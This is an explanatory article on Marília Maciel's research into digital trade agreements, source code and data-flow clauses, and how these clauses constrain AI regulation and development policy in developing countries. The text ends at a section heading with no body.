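# Marília Maciel on AI Governance, Digital Trade and Digital Diplomacy

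## Who is Marília Maciel, and how did she come to AI governance?

Marília Maciel is a Brazilian researcher who works on digital trade and internet policy at DiploFoundation, an organisation that trains diplomats. She studies the commitments governments make on data and software in trade agreements, and how much freedom those commitments leave governments, especially in developing countries, to regulate technology companies or build their own digital industries. Trade lawyers call this freedom "policy space". She approaches AI mostly through trade rules. In her main texts, she treats it as something that rules on data and software already affect, and writes little about AI systems as a separate subject.

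### Career

Maciel trained as a lawyer. Digital Watch's biographical page, *Marília Maciel*, lists a law degree from the Federal University of Pernambuco (2005), where she had a state research grant to study taxation and electronic commerce. It also lists a master's in Latin American integration from the Federal University of Santa Maria (2008). She then worked as a researcher and coordinator at the Center for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, part of the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institution. She also represented the center at the World Intellectual Property Organization's copyright committee.

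Maciel then joined the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization, where she represented the Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group. The organization makes policy for generic domains such as .com within ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the domain name system. Her term overlapped with her next job, as a senior researcher at DiploFoundation. *Marília Maciel*, an older biography from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, lists both roles as current. She also served on several other internet governance bodies and on the Global Commission.

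DiploFoundation, or Diplo, teaches diplomats and officials and does research. It has close ties to Digital Watch, an online observatory that publishes news and explanatory pages about digital policy negotiations. Diplo's director for digital policy edits Digital Watch, according to the observatory's page *Stephanie Borg Psaila*. Maciel has curated Digital Watch's pages on e-commerce, access and the digital divide.

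At Diplo her work turned towards trade. She was lead researcher on e-commerce for the Trade and Investment Advocacy Fund, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, ran that project with partners including the research group CUTS. In 2020, IISD and CUTS International, Geneva published a paper of hers on the e-commerce talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO). By 2022 her fields included AI, which the e-Governance Conference's *Marília Maciel* (2022) lists alongside the digital economy and cybersecurity. It also includes her in a session on public-sector automation titled "Should We Automate Just Because We Can?"

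The same conference page lists her as a doctoral candidate at the University of Bordeaux Montaigne. According to the author note in Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel's *Navigating the Digital Divide* (2024), she had completed her PhD by November 2024, with a thesis on how digital technology became a security matter between the United States and China.

Her job title varies by source. She was a senior researcher in 2022 and Head of Digital Commerce and Internet Policy in 2023. *Navegando la brecha digital* (2026), a July article by Morosini, Tasquetto and Maciel, is the most recent publication to give her title, and lists her as director of digital trade and internet policy. The title page of *Data and Digital Trade Law* (2026), her report published by IISD in April, lists her as "Director of Digital Trade and Economic Security". The journal received the July article in January, so the April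 title may be the newer one.

In May 2025 Maciel received the "Destaques em Governança da Internet no Brasil" award (roughly, "Highlights in Internet Governance in Brazil") at Brazil's Internet Forum. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee has organised the forum every year since 2011 as Brazil's preparatory meeting for the United Nations Internet Governance Forum, and the 2025 edition took place in Salvador, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Brazil 2025*. The award goes to people and organisations that have advanced inclusive and effective digital policy in Brazil. Digital Watch's *Diplo joins Brazil’s Internet Forum and celebrates CGI.br’s 30 years* ranks it among the country's most respected awards in the field, but Digital Watch is close to Maciel's employer, so this is a friendly assessment.

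### How trade agreements reach data and software

WTO members have bound themselves to a common set of treaties. The main ones cover goods (the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, or GATT), services (the General Agreement on Trade in Services, or GATS) and intellectual property. A member that thinks another has broken a rule can bring a complaint before a panel.

The services agreement can already apply to any government measure that directly or indirectly affects trade in services, including measures on data. A ban on sending data abroad might therefore breach it by shutting out a foreign cloud company. However, Maciel explains in the April report that while the duty to treat all members alike applies to every service, the duties to let foreign suppliers in and to treat them no worse than local ones apply only in sectors that a country has chosen to open.

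These treaties predate the boom of the commercial internet, and WTO members have not adapted them to it. Countries that wanted digital rules wrote them into preferential trade agreements, in which two or more countries give each other better terms than they owe to the rest of the WTO. The United States and Jordan included a non-binding provision on data flows in their agreement in 2000. Mexico and Panama agreed to the first binding one in 2014. By September 2025, a University of Lucerne database of trade agreements had 477 entries. Of these, 142 had a chapter on digital trade or e-commerce, 74 had provisions on cross-border data flows, and 44 had rules on data localisation, meaning requirements to store or process data inside the country.

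The most influential template is the e-commerce chapter of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven countries concluded in 2018 after the United States had left the original pact. Much of what such a chapter contains is uncontroversial. There are articles that give electronic signatures legal force, articles on consumer protection and spam, and an obligation to have some law on personal data. The disputes are about a handful of clauses that restrict what a government may do:

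- it must not charge customs duties on electronic transmissions;
- it must allow cross-border data flows;
- it must not impose data localisation;
- it must not make companies hand over their source code, the human-readable instructions of a program, as a condition of market access (the source code clause).

Maciel's teaching slides, *Contemporary Trends in Digital (Trade) Governance and Rulemaking* (2025), present the bargain behind thirty years of digital trade rules with some sympathy for both sides. Countries got a global internet, consumer choice and access to markets. The "flipside" was that governments had less room to set their own policies.

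How much less depends largely on the exceptions, the provisions that permit a measure the treaty would otherwise forbid. Under the CPTPP, for example, a government must let any company that the chapter covers send data abroad electronically, personal data included, if the company does so for its business. If a government that has signed the treaty ordered private clinics to keep patient records on domestic servers and send no copies abroad, the order would conflict with this rule and could stand only if an exception covered it.

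A government defending a measure can invoke the general exceptions, which apply across the agreement or the whole chapter and are usually modelled on the GATT and the GATS. Maciel calls these exceptions horizontal. Under WTO case law, the measure must serve one of the aims on a closed list, be necessary for that aim, and not amount to arbitrary or unjustified discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Maciel writes that governments often succeed on necessity but then fail the last requirement. Morosini and colleagues count one successful defence in forty attempts.

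Because those odds are poor, many countries also write an exception into the data article, which Maciel calls a vertical exception. The common version lets a government depart from the rule for a "legitimate public policy objective" if the measure does not discriminate unjustifiably and restricts no more than the objective requires. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, an Asia-Pacific agreement that includes China, goes much further on security by letting each government judge for itself whether its security interests call for the measure. This gives governments the most freedom but leaves their trading partners with the least certainty. According to Maciel, the basic rules on data are much alike from treaty to treaty, and the real differences are in the exceptions. The clinic order could therefore be lawful under one agreement and breach another with almost the same basic rule.

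### The Joint Initiative on e-commerce

The WTO has had a work programme on e-commerce since 1998, open to all members, but it is exploratory and has no mandate to negotiate rules. New rules for the whole organisation need consensus, which members have found increasingly hard to reach, so a group of them went ahead on their own. Digital Watch's *The WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce* gives the chronology. In December 2017, at a ministerial conference in Buenos Aires, 71 members announced exploratory work. In January 2019, at Davos, 76 members declared that they would negotiate, with Australia, Japan and Singapore leading the process. By the end there were 91 participants.

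Few poorer countries took part. Five least developed countries did (Benin, Burkina Faso, the Gambia, Laos and Myanmar), Africa and the Caribbean had the lowest representation, and no developing Pacific island state joined. India and South Africa did not join either, and in 2021 they and Namibia disputed the legality of such initiatives.

The three convenors published a draft Agreement on Electronic Commerce on 26 July 2024. It lacks the rules that had made the talks matter most to people in Maciel's field, those on data flows, data localisation and source code. The convenors dropped them after the United States withdrew its support in October 2023. The draft still covers topics such as electronic contracts, spam, personal data protection and open government data, and includes a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. In December 2024, 72 participants endorsed the text, but Brazil,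 the United States, Indonesia and Türkiye were among those that did not. Digital Watch attributes the refusals to a development chapter that critics found unambitious, discontent with the provisions on customs duties, and a general retreat from trade liberalisation.

The agreement is still not part of WTO law. Its supporters asked the WTO's General Council to add it in February and December 2025, but both requests failed for lack of consensus, according to the declaration on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 28 March 2026, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to apply the agreement among themselves once 45 of them have formally accepted it, according to *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), a joint statement on the website of Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO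 status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reported that the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in July in questioning the deal's standing at the WTO. By October the group had grown to 67, and Switzerland had opened a consultation on the agreement that runs until 28 January 2027, according to Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*.

### From data and software to AI

These treaty clauses affect AI, although none was about AI when negotiators first drafted them, because trade law covers what AI systems are made from. In the April 2026 report, Maciel names three essential inputs: data, processing power and algorithms. Specialised chips are goods, and rented computing capacity is a service. Training data often comes from several countries, so a rule on cross-border data flows helps determine who may collect it and where they may process it. Maciel gives data the most weight of the three, and her slides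 for a March webinar, *Shaping the Global Data Economy* (2026), list it as an "Essential input to AI".

In *The Renaissance of Industrial Policy and Its Articulation With Data Governance*, Maciel describes an economic loop in which a firm with more data becomes more productive, does more business and so gathers still more data. If that is right, a treaty rule that lets data leave a country freely also influences which firms and countries benefit from the loop, and AI makes that influence more important.

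Trade rules on source code also affect AI governance. Biased or unrepresentative training data can lead to discrimination in lending, hiring or access to services, according to the April report. An authority that suspects a lender's scoring system of discriminating may want to inspect its code, but a source code clause limits when a government may demand access. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, also protects the algorithms expressed in source code, so its clause covers more of what an AI regulator would ask for.

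AI has recently begun to appear by name in trade agreements. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in June 2020, includes work on frameworks for the safe and responsible use of AI, and the Lucerne database now lists AI as one of ten "new data economy issues". Maciel finds that most provisions on these newer topics only encourage cooperation. The older clauses on data and source code have more legal force, but an AI specialist who skipped the trade chapters would miss them.

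### Her main texts

- December 2020: Guglya and Maciel's *Addressing the Digital Divide in the Joint Statement Initiative on E-Commerce* (2020), with Leonila Guglya, examines the proposals on data and source code in the Joint Initiative and what they could mean for the gap between rich and poor countries.
- 2023: *The Renaissance of Industrial Policy and Its Articulation With Data Governance*, by Maciel alone, is a short article on why a country that wants a digital industry needs a policy on access to data.
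- November 2024: *Navigating the Digital Divide*, by Morosini and colleagues (Fábio Morosini, Lucas Tasquetto and Maciel), asks why Latin American countries sign so many digital trade agreements on other countries' models, and proposes binding provisions on development.
- April 2026: *Data and Digital Trade Law*, by Maciel alone, is her fullest survey of why governments restrict data flows and how trade agreements respond, with policy options for developing countries.
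- July 2026: *Navegando la brecha digital*, by Morosini and colleagues, is an updated Spanish version of the 2024 paper and takes in the trade policy of Donald Trump's second term.

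## How can trade agreements limit what governments may demand of AI companies?

Maciel's fullest treatment of source code clauses is Section 4 of her 2020 paper with Leonila Guglya. They wrote the paper for officials from developing countries while members of the Joint Initiative were still negotiating the subject. The section covers regulation and whether poorer countries can learn from the software they import.

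### What source code is and how the law protects it

Programmers write source code in languages such as C++ or Python. Before a C++ program can run, a compiler must turn it into object code, which a machine can execute but a person can't practically read. Companies usually deliver only the object code, which helps them keep the source code secret. Guglya and Maciel explain that turning object code back into something readable is slow and expensive, so a buyer who finds even a small fault has to wait for the vendor to fix it.

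Copyright protects source code as soon as a programmer writes it, but it covers only the text, so a competitor who writes different code to do the same job does not infringe it. A patent can protect the idea behind a program if the idea is original enough, but the applicant has to disclose the invention. Most companies therefore rely on trade secret law, which requires no registration, applies at once and lasts as long as the secret does. However, it only stops people from getting or using the secret dishonestly, so a rival who arrives at the same method independently, or by taking apart a product, has generally done nothing wrong.

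The WTO's intellectual property agreement, known as TRIPS, sets a minimum standard for protecting trade secrets. Guglya and Maciel conclude that it does not prevent a government from asking for source code, as long as the company has a legal remedy if someone misuses the code. Source code clauses go further because they restrict the request itself.

Governments have many reasons to make such requests. Tax authorities check tax software for signs of evasion, and financial regulators check high-speed trading programs for market abuse. A safety agency may want to examine the code in a pacemaker or a self-driving car before approving it. A competition authority may suspect that an online marketplace ranks its own products above those of independent sellers. Guglya and Maciel also list auditing algorithms for bias and discrimination, the reason closest to AI governance today.

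### What the Joint Initiative proposals would have forbidden

Developed countries submitted all the proposals on source code. Each would have barred members from requiring access to, or transfer of, code belonging to a person or company from another member. Some also covered algorithms, and some covered products that contain software, which could include cars and factory machinery. Most proposals applied only when a government made access a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software, but others had no such limit.

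The exceptions varied even more. They included critical infrastructure, certification procedures, public procurement, freely negotiated contracts, patent applications and security interests, but Guglya and Maciel found no proposal with a complete set. The 2024 WTO text included none of this, although similar clauses are in force in other treaties.

Guglya and Maciel make a legal argument about the spread of technology. WTO rules on investment still let a government require a foreign investor to share technology. As more products run on software, a ban on asking for source code would take away much of that power. Least developed countries would have accepted a duty stricter than TRIPS, even though they do not yet have to apply TRIPS in full. Guglya and Maciel suggest negotiating specific exceptions for them. But Section 4 has no example of a country that obtained code in this way and built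 an industry with it. Code is of little use without engineers who can maintain and adapt it, so the poorest countries may lose less in practice than the legal argument implies.

### A credit-scoring system under four treaties

A hypothetical case, not from Maciel's work, shows how much the wording matters. A financial regulator suspects that a foreign company's credit-scoring system gives lower scores to applicants from certain districts, and it wants to inspect the source code before any bank may buy the system.

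The regulator would probably be in breach of the CPTPP. Article 14.17, which Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces, forbids members from making access to source code a condition of sale. The ban applies only to mass-market software, so it would probably cover a standard package but might not cover a system the company built for a single bank. It also excludes software for critical infrastructure, but governments disagree on what that includes. A bank could still negotiate for the code in its own contract.

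Another exception in the article lets a government require changes to source code so that the software complies with the law, but it does not let the government demand to see the code. In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a policy brief from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) regard this as a serious gap because auditors of AI systems may need to see the code. The government could invoke the general exceptions instead, but the brief cites legal scholars who would allow code demands on those grounds only in exceptional, high-risk cases.

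A state-owned bank might find it easier to get a system's source code, because the CPTPP's e-commerce chapter does not apply to government procurement. A public body buying the system for its own use could therefore insist on the code. Guglya and Maciel report that some analysts feared source code clauses would stop governments from preferring open-source software, which anyone may read and change, in their purchases. The exclusion for procurement answers much of that worry.

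The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), whose ban also covers algorithms, has a wider exception. A regulator or court may require a company to hand over source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. The regulator would have a good case if it opened an inspection of this particular system, but a requirement that every vendor submit code before sale would be harder to defend because of the word "specific".

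Canada and Mexico belong to both treaties, so a Canadian regulator could have firmer grounds for demanding code from an American vendor than from a Japanese one selling a similar product. Guglya and Maciel warned in 2020 that such a patchwork of rules would add complexity and make the law less certain.

Morosini and colleagues note that the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) has no source code clause. A regulator could therefore ask for the code under RCEP, although its government might have given up that freedom in another treaty.

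The digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine is a newer model. Its exception for regulators leaves out the word "specific" and also covers "designated conformity assessment" bodies, which check whether products meet legal requirements. The regulator could therefore inspect the system before sale with much less legal risk. Jones and colleagues call the drafting significant progress, but they object that the treaty does not define these bodies, so a private auditor might not qualify. The exception also does not cover a consumer group or trade union that wants to examine a system before its introduction.

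### Are the clauses worth having?

The first argument for source code clauses is that they prevent forced disclosure. A government can require a company to hand over its code in exchange for a licence or safety certificate, then pass the code to a local competitor. Courts cannot restore a trade secret once it is public. The United States accused China of unfair technology transfer practices and put extra tariffs on more than half of its imports from China. The European Union and Japan had reservations about the American approach but joined the United States in condemning forced technology transfer. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), an explainer from a technology industry association, describes the clauses as safeguards against such demands and stresses that regulators can still obtain code for specific investigations.

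Jones and colleagues find little compelling evidence that the clauses give companies extra protection. They argue that the governments that force disclosure have not signed treaties containing the clauses, and that a company normally has to persuade its own government to invoke them, whereas it can enforce trade secret law directly in the courts. The second argument is harder to rebut than the first, which could weaken if China joins the CPTPP. China applied in 2021 and would have to accept the agreement's source code clause if admitted.

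Critics also doubt that an exception for investigations is enough. Data Privacy Brasil's *The intersection between AI regulation in the South and digital trade clauses* describes a WTO Public Forum panel in September 2023 at which Deborah James of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, argued that the exceptions serve regulators and courts after the fact and cover only known risks. Mariana Rielli, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, pointed out that Brazil's draft AI law included duties that would apply before any harm occurred. Signing a treaty with a source code clause could make some of those duties harder to enforce.

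The USMCA wording is ambiguous. An "inspection" or "examination" can take place before a product goes on sale, so the exception is not limited to cases where someone has already been harmed. But many AI rules call for routine audits, and a routine audit of all high-risk systems is hard to describe as a specific inspection. Jones and colleagues report that the European Union narrowed its AI Act during drafting to keep it consistent with source code commitments in its trade agreements. If so, the clauses can affect a law even when no government brings a complaint.

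### Does an AI regulator need the source code?

A regulator can sometimes test for discrimination without seeing the source code. The credit regulator could invent several thousand loan applicants, change only their home district and compare the scores. This is black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. It could reveal discrimination, but it would be less useful for showing why the system discriminates or for finding faults in cases that nobody thought to test.

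Reading the code may not explain much either. The code contains the scoring rules if programmers wrote them by hand, but if the system learned to score from past loans, much of what matters is in its training data and its weights, the numbers it acquired during training. Section 4 of the 2020 paper treats AI mainly as complex code and does not discuss weights. It defines source code as instructions that a programmer writes and a person can read, which seems to exclude weights. On that definition, a CPTPP member could demand weights and training data without breaching the source code clause.

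Jones and colleagues are less confident, because the treaties generally do not define source code and the computer scientists they consulted said there is no settled definition. They think a panel might reasonably read the term to include algorithms, training data and datasets. That reading seems doubtful for data, which does not instruct a computer to do anything, but a company could use the uncertainty to resist or delay a request.

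They worry most about application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside programs communicate with a system. They argue that if "source code" also covers APIs, even black-box testing becomes difficult. The danger is probably smaller than they suggest, because an auditor can query a system through its API without reading the code behind it. A treaty could remove the doubt by stating, as they recommend, that the clause does not cover APIs.

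They argue more broadly that auditors do better work with more access. A thorough audit may require the weights, training data, developer's documentation and internal test results, as well as the code. A regulator with full access to source code but nothing else would still struggle to judge a modern AI model. Companies usually decide how much outsiders see, and a weak audit can give a system an unearned reputation for safety.

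Jones and colleagues would prefer to drop source code clauses. Governments could instead adapt the trade secrets articles already found in trade agreements to forbid dishonest acquisition and use of code without restricting regulation. Jones and colleagues admit that companies would then depend on foreign courts to enforce their rights, which is a familiar difficulty. They recommend that governments that keep the clauses define source code narrowly and include a broad exception for regulation, modelled on the one the European Union uses for personal data.

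### The American reversal of October 2023

The United States had done more than any other country to spread rules on source code and data flows. When it withdrew its support for them at the WTO, it also disrupted talks on the same subjects in the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a separate US-led initiative. The US Trade Representative's office said it wanted enough policy space for a domestic debate. Morosini and colleagues report that Katherine Tai, then the Trade Representative, said the real issue was whether companies or governments would decide when data could move and when companies had to disclose source code.

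Many people took this as a sign that Washington wanted to regulate its large technology companies. In *The WTO Joint Initiative stabilised ‘Agreement on Electronic commerce’* (2024), Maciel accepts that explanation but thinks it is incomplete. She also attributes the change to Washington's "aggressive industrial policy" and its decision to treat important technologies, and the data behind them, as a matter of national security. She cites executive orders on sensitive data and the controversy over TikTok as evidence. She adds that Washington had begun to seek wider security exceptions in digital trade agreements, as China had done for years.

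Her explanation is persuasive for data flows, since the executive orders aimed to keep Americans' data away from foreign adversaries. It is less convincing for source code, where her examples don't apply and the wish to regulate AI is a simpler explanation. When the United States objected to the 2024 WTO text, it singled out the security exception as inadequate, which supports her on security more generally.

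Maciel wrote that dropping these topics was "not entirely negative", because rich countries were still reconsidering their exceptions and developing countries would probably need even longer to work out their interests. The drawback was that governments would continue to make such rules in smaller agreements, each with its own wording.

New Zealand had also stopped negotiating source code clauses, according to Jones and colleagues. It did so after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address Māori concerns about bias in the design and training of algorithms. Britain, the European Union, Australia, Singapore and Japan kept the clauses, with revised wording.

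### The clause returns in bilateral agreements

The American retreat was short. During Donald Trump's second term, the United States has concluded "agreements on reciprocal trade" with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten have a source code clause, according to CCIA. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other.

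The White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) shows how the clause has changed. Malaysia may not require American companies to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. It also may not make them buy or favour a particular technology. The United States makes no matching promise. The Taiwan agreement merely records that the American authorities have no such measures against Taiwanese companies.

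All ten agreements repeat almost word for word the USMCA exception for a specific investigation or inspection. "Other proprietary knowledge" could easily include a model's weights and confidential training data, but the exception mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. A regulator investigating a credit-scoring model might have a clear right to the code but a weaker claim to the weights, which would be more informative.

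Malaysia negotiated more exceptions than most. It may require access to software for critical infrastructure, and the clause does not apply to measures it takes "for prudential reasons". In financial regulation, that phrase usually means keeping banks and the financial system sound. A Malaysian regulator could use this exception if it feared that a scoring system was leading banks to make bad loans. The exception would be harder to use against discrimination toward borrowers. Five of the ten clauses, including Malaysia's, expressly exclude government procurement.

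This one-sided form fits Maciel's emphasis on industrial policy, since the United States remains free to demand code while limiting its partners' freedom to do so. It does not prove her explanation of the 2023 decision, which a different administration made. Morosini and colleagues report that technology companies had also pressed the new administration to take the lead in digital trade again.

Enforcement also differs from that of an ordinary trade agreement. A government that believes the other has broken its promises should seek consultations when practicable, but may then act under its own law. The Bangladesh agreement is the most explicit about this. CCIA notes that if consultations fail, the United States may return some or all Bangladeshi goods to the tariff rate it announced in April 2025. A dispute over one company's software could therefore raise tariffs for exporters who have nothing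 to do with AI.

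## What does she advise developing countries to do about data and AI?

### The data poverty trap

Maciel's advice starts from what the economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp call the "data poverty trap", in which firms with little data struggle to grow and collect more. A delivery company with records of a million past trips can predict traffic and demand better than a rival with a thousand, so it wins the customers and the rival stays small. In her 2023 article on industrial policy, Maciel applies the idea to industries and countries as well as firms. She argues that the returns to data are very high at the beginning, so those who miss this stage find it hard to catch up.

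Many developing countries produce plenty of data but have little access to it. Their citizens use free email and social media, and the companies that run these services keep the data and use technical barriers and intellectual property law to exclude others. According to United Nations figures from 2021, cited by Morosini and colleagues, the United States and China had half of the world's hyperscale data centres and 90% of the market value of the largest platforms.

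Maciel emphasises policies for data access and sharing because data, unlike a raw material such as iron ore, is not used up when a firm uses it. A government can therefore widen access without taking the data away from the company that collected it. Her main example is the European Union, which combined free movement of data inside its borders with laws on who may obtain and share it.

The trap is a theoretical result from Farboodi and Veldkamp's model of firms. In that model, the returns to data shrink in the long run, because a prediction that is already good can improve only a little. If the same holds for countries, latecomers need help mainly with the first stage, and the leaders' advantage does not keep growing forever. A company that must share its data with rivals also has less reason to collect it, a drawback of compulsory sharing that the 2023 article does not discuss.

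Carolina Rossini of the University of Massachusetts spoke on a panel with Maciel in Rio de Janeiro in August 2026. According to *The Data Trilemma*, Data Privacy Brasil's report on the discussion, Rossini argued that opening up data may strengthen the companies that already dominate if everyone has the same data but only some have the computing power, money and organisation to use it. She would make sharing compulsory only where access is essential for competing or for exercising a right, as it may be in payments or healthcare.

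Part of the scarcity also has domestic causes. Cristiane Rauen, who represented the Brazilian government on the panel, said that 86% of industrial data in Brazil goes unused, compared with 70% worldwide. In the public consultation behind her figures, 53% of respondents named the lack of a data-oriented culture in organisations as a barrier to sharing, a problem that trade agreements do not cause. Maciel had conceded in 2023 that no country had yet fully worked out how to reconcile industrial and trade goals with economic justice.

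### Why does Latin America copy other countries' treaties?

Governments also need the legal freedom to carry out a good data policy. Morosini and colleagues say Latin American governments have been giving up some of that freedom, although the region has little digital industry. They cite a 2021 study that found Latin American countries had signed 53% of the world's preferential trade agreements with provisions on e-commerce and data flows. Slightly more than half of those agreements were with other developing countries, mostly in the same region.

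Most of these treaties follow the CPTPP or its drafts. Chile, a CPTPP member, used the same template in its bilateral agreements with Uruguay, Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. The South American bloc Mercosur, to which all four belong, adopted a similarly structured e-commerce agreement in 2021. The European and Chinese models have had little influence beyond the region's agreements with the EU and China.

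Morosini and colleagues offer two main explanations. A country without a digital industry has few companies asking its negotiators for protection, and some governments lack the technical staff to draft an alternative. Politics also mattered. Brazil moved towards the American model under Michel Temer and Jair Bolsonaro, and the shift slowed after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to office in 2023. Chile, Mexico and Peru joined the CPTPP, which follows that model, because they expected more exports and foreign investment.

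The paper calls the template a potential trap, because a government that signs today may find later that it cannot favour a new domestic industry. It does not compare digital industries in countries that signed with those in countries that did not, so the size of the damage is unknown. Its legal argument is stronger. Most Latin American countries have no binding commitments on data flows or source code towards the United States or China, the two largest digital powers, and can still change course.

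That opportunity is shrinking. The July 2026 update warns about the bilateral agreements Washington negotiated in 2025. Four Latin American countries have concluded one, and Argentina's 2025 framework with the United States formally backed rule changes that ease data transfers there.

### Binding terms on development

For countries that keep negotiating, Morosini and colleagues recommend terms that oblige richer partners to help. Such terms are rare. In a 2022 study of the Lucerne database, Agarwal and Mishra found provisions on digital inclusion in only five of 379 trade agreements. The only extensive one, in the agreement between Britain and New Zealand, commits both sides to cooperate and suggests ways to do so, such as improving digital skills. Another 57 agreements had terms, mostly non-binding, that supported small firms in digital trade. These counts are four years old and may understate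 current practice.

Small firms matter because they make up 99.5% of companies in Latin America and provide 61% of formal jobs. Complying with a treaty that raises data protection standards can be a minor expense for a multinational but a serious one for a shop with five employees. The CPTPP has a general chapter on small businesses, but it mostly concerns sharing information, and governments cannot enforce it through dispute settlement. The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement goes further, with commitments to cooperate on credit, public contracts and help with compliance.

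The usual way to accommodate poorer countries is special and differential treatment, which gives them more time, lighter obligations or assistance. In the Joint Initiative, Guatemala, Ecuador and Paraguay asked for more time to apply the rules. Extra time may not help much if a country has neither the staff nor the equipment to use it.

Côte d'Ivoire therefore proposed to tie duties to assistance, and Indonesia and China added to its text. Each developing country would have sorted the agreement's provisions into three groups:

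- those it would apply as soon as the agreement took effect;
- those it would apply after a transition period;
- those it would apply only after receiving assistance.

A government without the expertise to set up an electronic signature system could have put that article in the last group, and would not have had to apply it until it received help. The model was the WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures and already links duties to capacity in this way.

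The 2024 draft is much weaker. Assistance is voluntary, and a country cannot make its obligations conditional on receiving it. When the agreement takes effect, a country must also list the provisions it needs help with, whereas an earlier draft allowed another year. Morosini and colleagues worry that richer members could use offers of training to press poorer ones to join.

In her own commentary on the draft, Maciel doubts that the development provisions will serve their purpose, because most of them require only best efforts. She counts 32 uses of "endeavour" and 11 of "encourage". The count is a crude measure because it covers the whole text, not just the development provisions. Soft wording can also spare poor countries duties they could not meet. Her comparison with the customs agreement is better evidence, because it shows that WTO members have accepted firmer terms before.

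Others have viewed the draft more favourably. In *The Joint Statement on E-commerce*, trade law scholar Henry Gao calls the final package "quite impressive" given how hard the negotiations had been. Jose, in *What Developing Countries Should Know About Negotiations for a New Global Agreement*, points to the flexibilities that developing countries would have in applying it. Maciel also sees benefits in common rules on matters such as customs procedures and digital trust. She cites an early OECD estimate that the agreement could make global digital markets about 30% more open, but adds that nobody yet knows how much of the gain poorer countries would receive.

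### Nigeria's exception for data flows

Assistance does not help a government whose development policy would break the treaty. The general exceptions in WTO law cover aims such as public morals and health, but do not list industrial development. Brazil tried to defend tax breaks for locally made technology by arguing that they promoted digital inclusion and so protected public morals. The WTO panel accepted this broad reading of morals but ruled that Brazil had not shown the tax breaks were necessary.

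In the Joint Initiative, Nigeria proposed letting developing and least developed countries take whatever measures on cross-border data flows they considered appropriate. For example, a government could have ordered foreign mobile-payment companies to keep transaction records in the country, then helped local firms use them to build credit-scoring systems. It would not have had to convince a panel that the order was necessary. RCEP already gives its members similar freedom on security, while Nigeria wanted it for development.

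Morosini and colleagues think developing countries would have had the best chance of success with this exception. They base this partly on their count of one successful defence in forty, but they give no source and the count seems too low. WTO judges upheld a French ban on asbestos, an American import ban on shrimp caught without protection for sea turtles, and American rules on labelling tuna as dolphin-safe. The United States won the shrimp and tuna cases after losing the first round and revising its measures, so the count depends partly on whether it includes such second rounds.

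Three successes would still be a poor record, and none of these cases concerned data. But a low success rate does not show that the exceptions are almost useless, because litigated cases are a biased sample. Governments tend to challenge measures they expect to defeat, and a measure that an exception clearly protects may never reach a panel.

Nigeria's proposal was never really tested, because the talks on data flows collapsed after the United States withdrew its support. Morosini and colleagues expect that rich countries would have resisted it because China could have claimed the same freedom. China announced in September 2025 that it would no longer seek special treatment in new WTO negotiations, which may make that objection easier to answer. Trading partners would still dislike a rule that one side could disregard whenever it wished.

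The authors mainly advise developing countries to put less effort into escaping obligations, including through such opt-outs, and more into working out what help they need and getting binding commitments to provide it. For AI, that could mean help with training workers for the data economy and adapting imported systems to local conditions, including where biased data makes those systems unreliable.

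### Different options for large and small countries

Fewer than one in six of the trade agreements in the Lucerne database have provisions on cross-border data flows, so most governments still have choices to make. In her March 2026 presentation, Maciel argues that the wider economic order is changing and that developing countries have a chance to renegotiate its digital rules. She objects to treating free data flows as a development policy in themselves, though she does not tell countries to stop data from leaving. If a country exports raw data and imports finished AI services, open flows may make its dependence more permanent unless it also has policies on industry, regulation and competition.

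Maciel suggests that each government first decide where it can realistically earn money from data, whether by collecting or storing it, analysing it, or building products with it. A country with cheap electricity could host data centres, for instance, while one with good agricultural records might do better with software for farmers.

The size of a country's market determines how much its government can demand from foreign companies. A large country may be able to make them share technology or invest locally in return for access to its consumers, where its treaties still allow this. If a small country tries the same thing, the companies may leave. Maciel suggests that smaller economies instead cooperate with other developing countries or pursue joint projects between government and business.

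Developing countries can also bargain as a region. Maciel points to the digital economy agreement of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and to the Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area. *Digital economy at a crossroads*, a 2026 article by von der Weid, Görgen and Maciel, includes the African protocol among the alternative models of governance it discusses. Africa had good reason to coordinate. In 2023, Maciel described the continent as fragmented, with Nigeria using or considering data localisation to build its industry while taking part in WTO talks meant to establish free data flows.

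However, a regional agreement does not guarantee different rules. Mercosur negotiated as a bloc and still borrowed heavily from the CPTPP. Regional bargaining will help most where members have already agreed on what they want. Morosini and colleagues doubt that one strategy could suit all of Latin America.

### What would it cost to restrict data flows?

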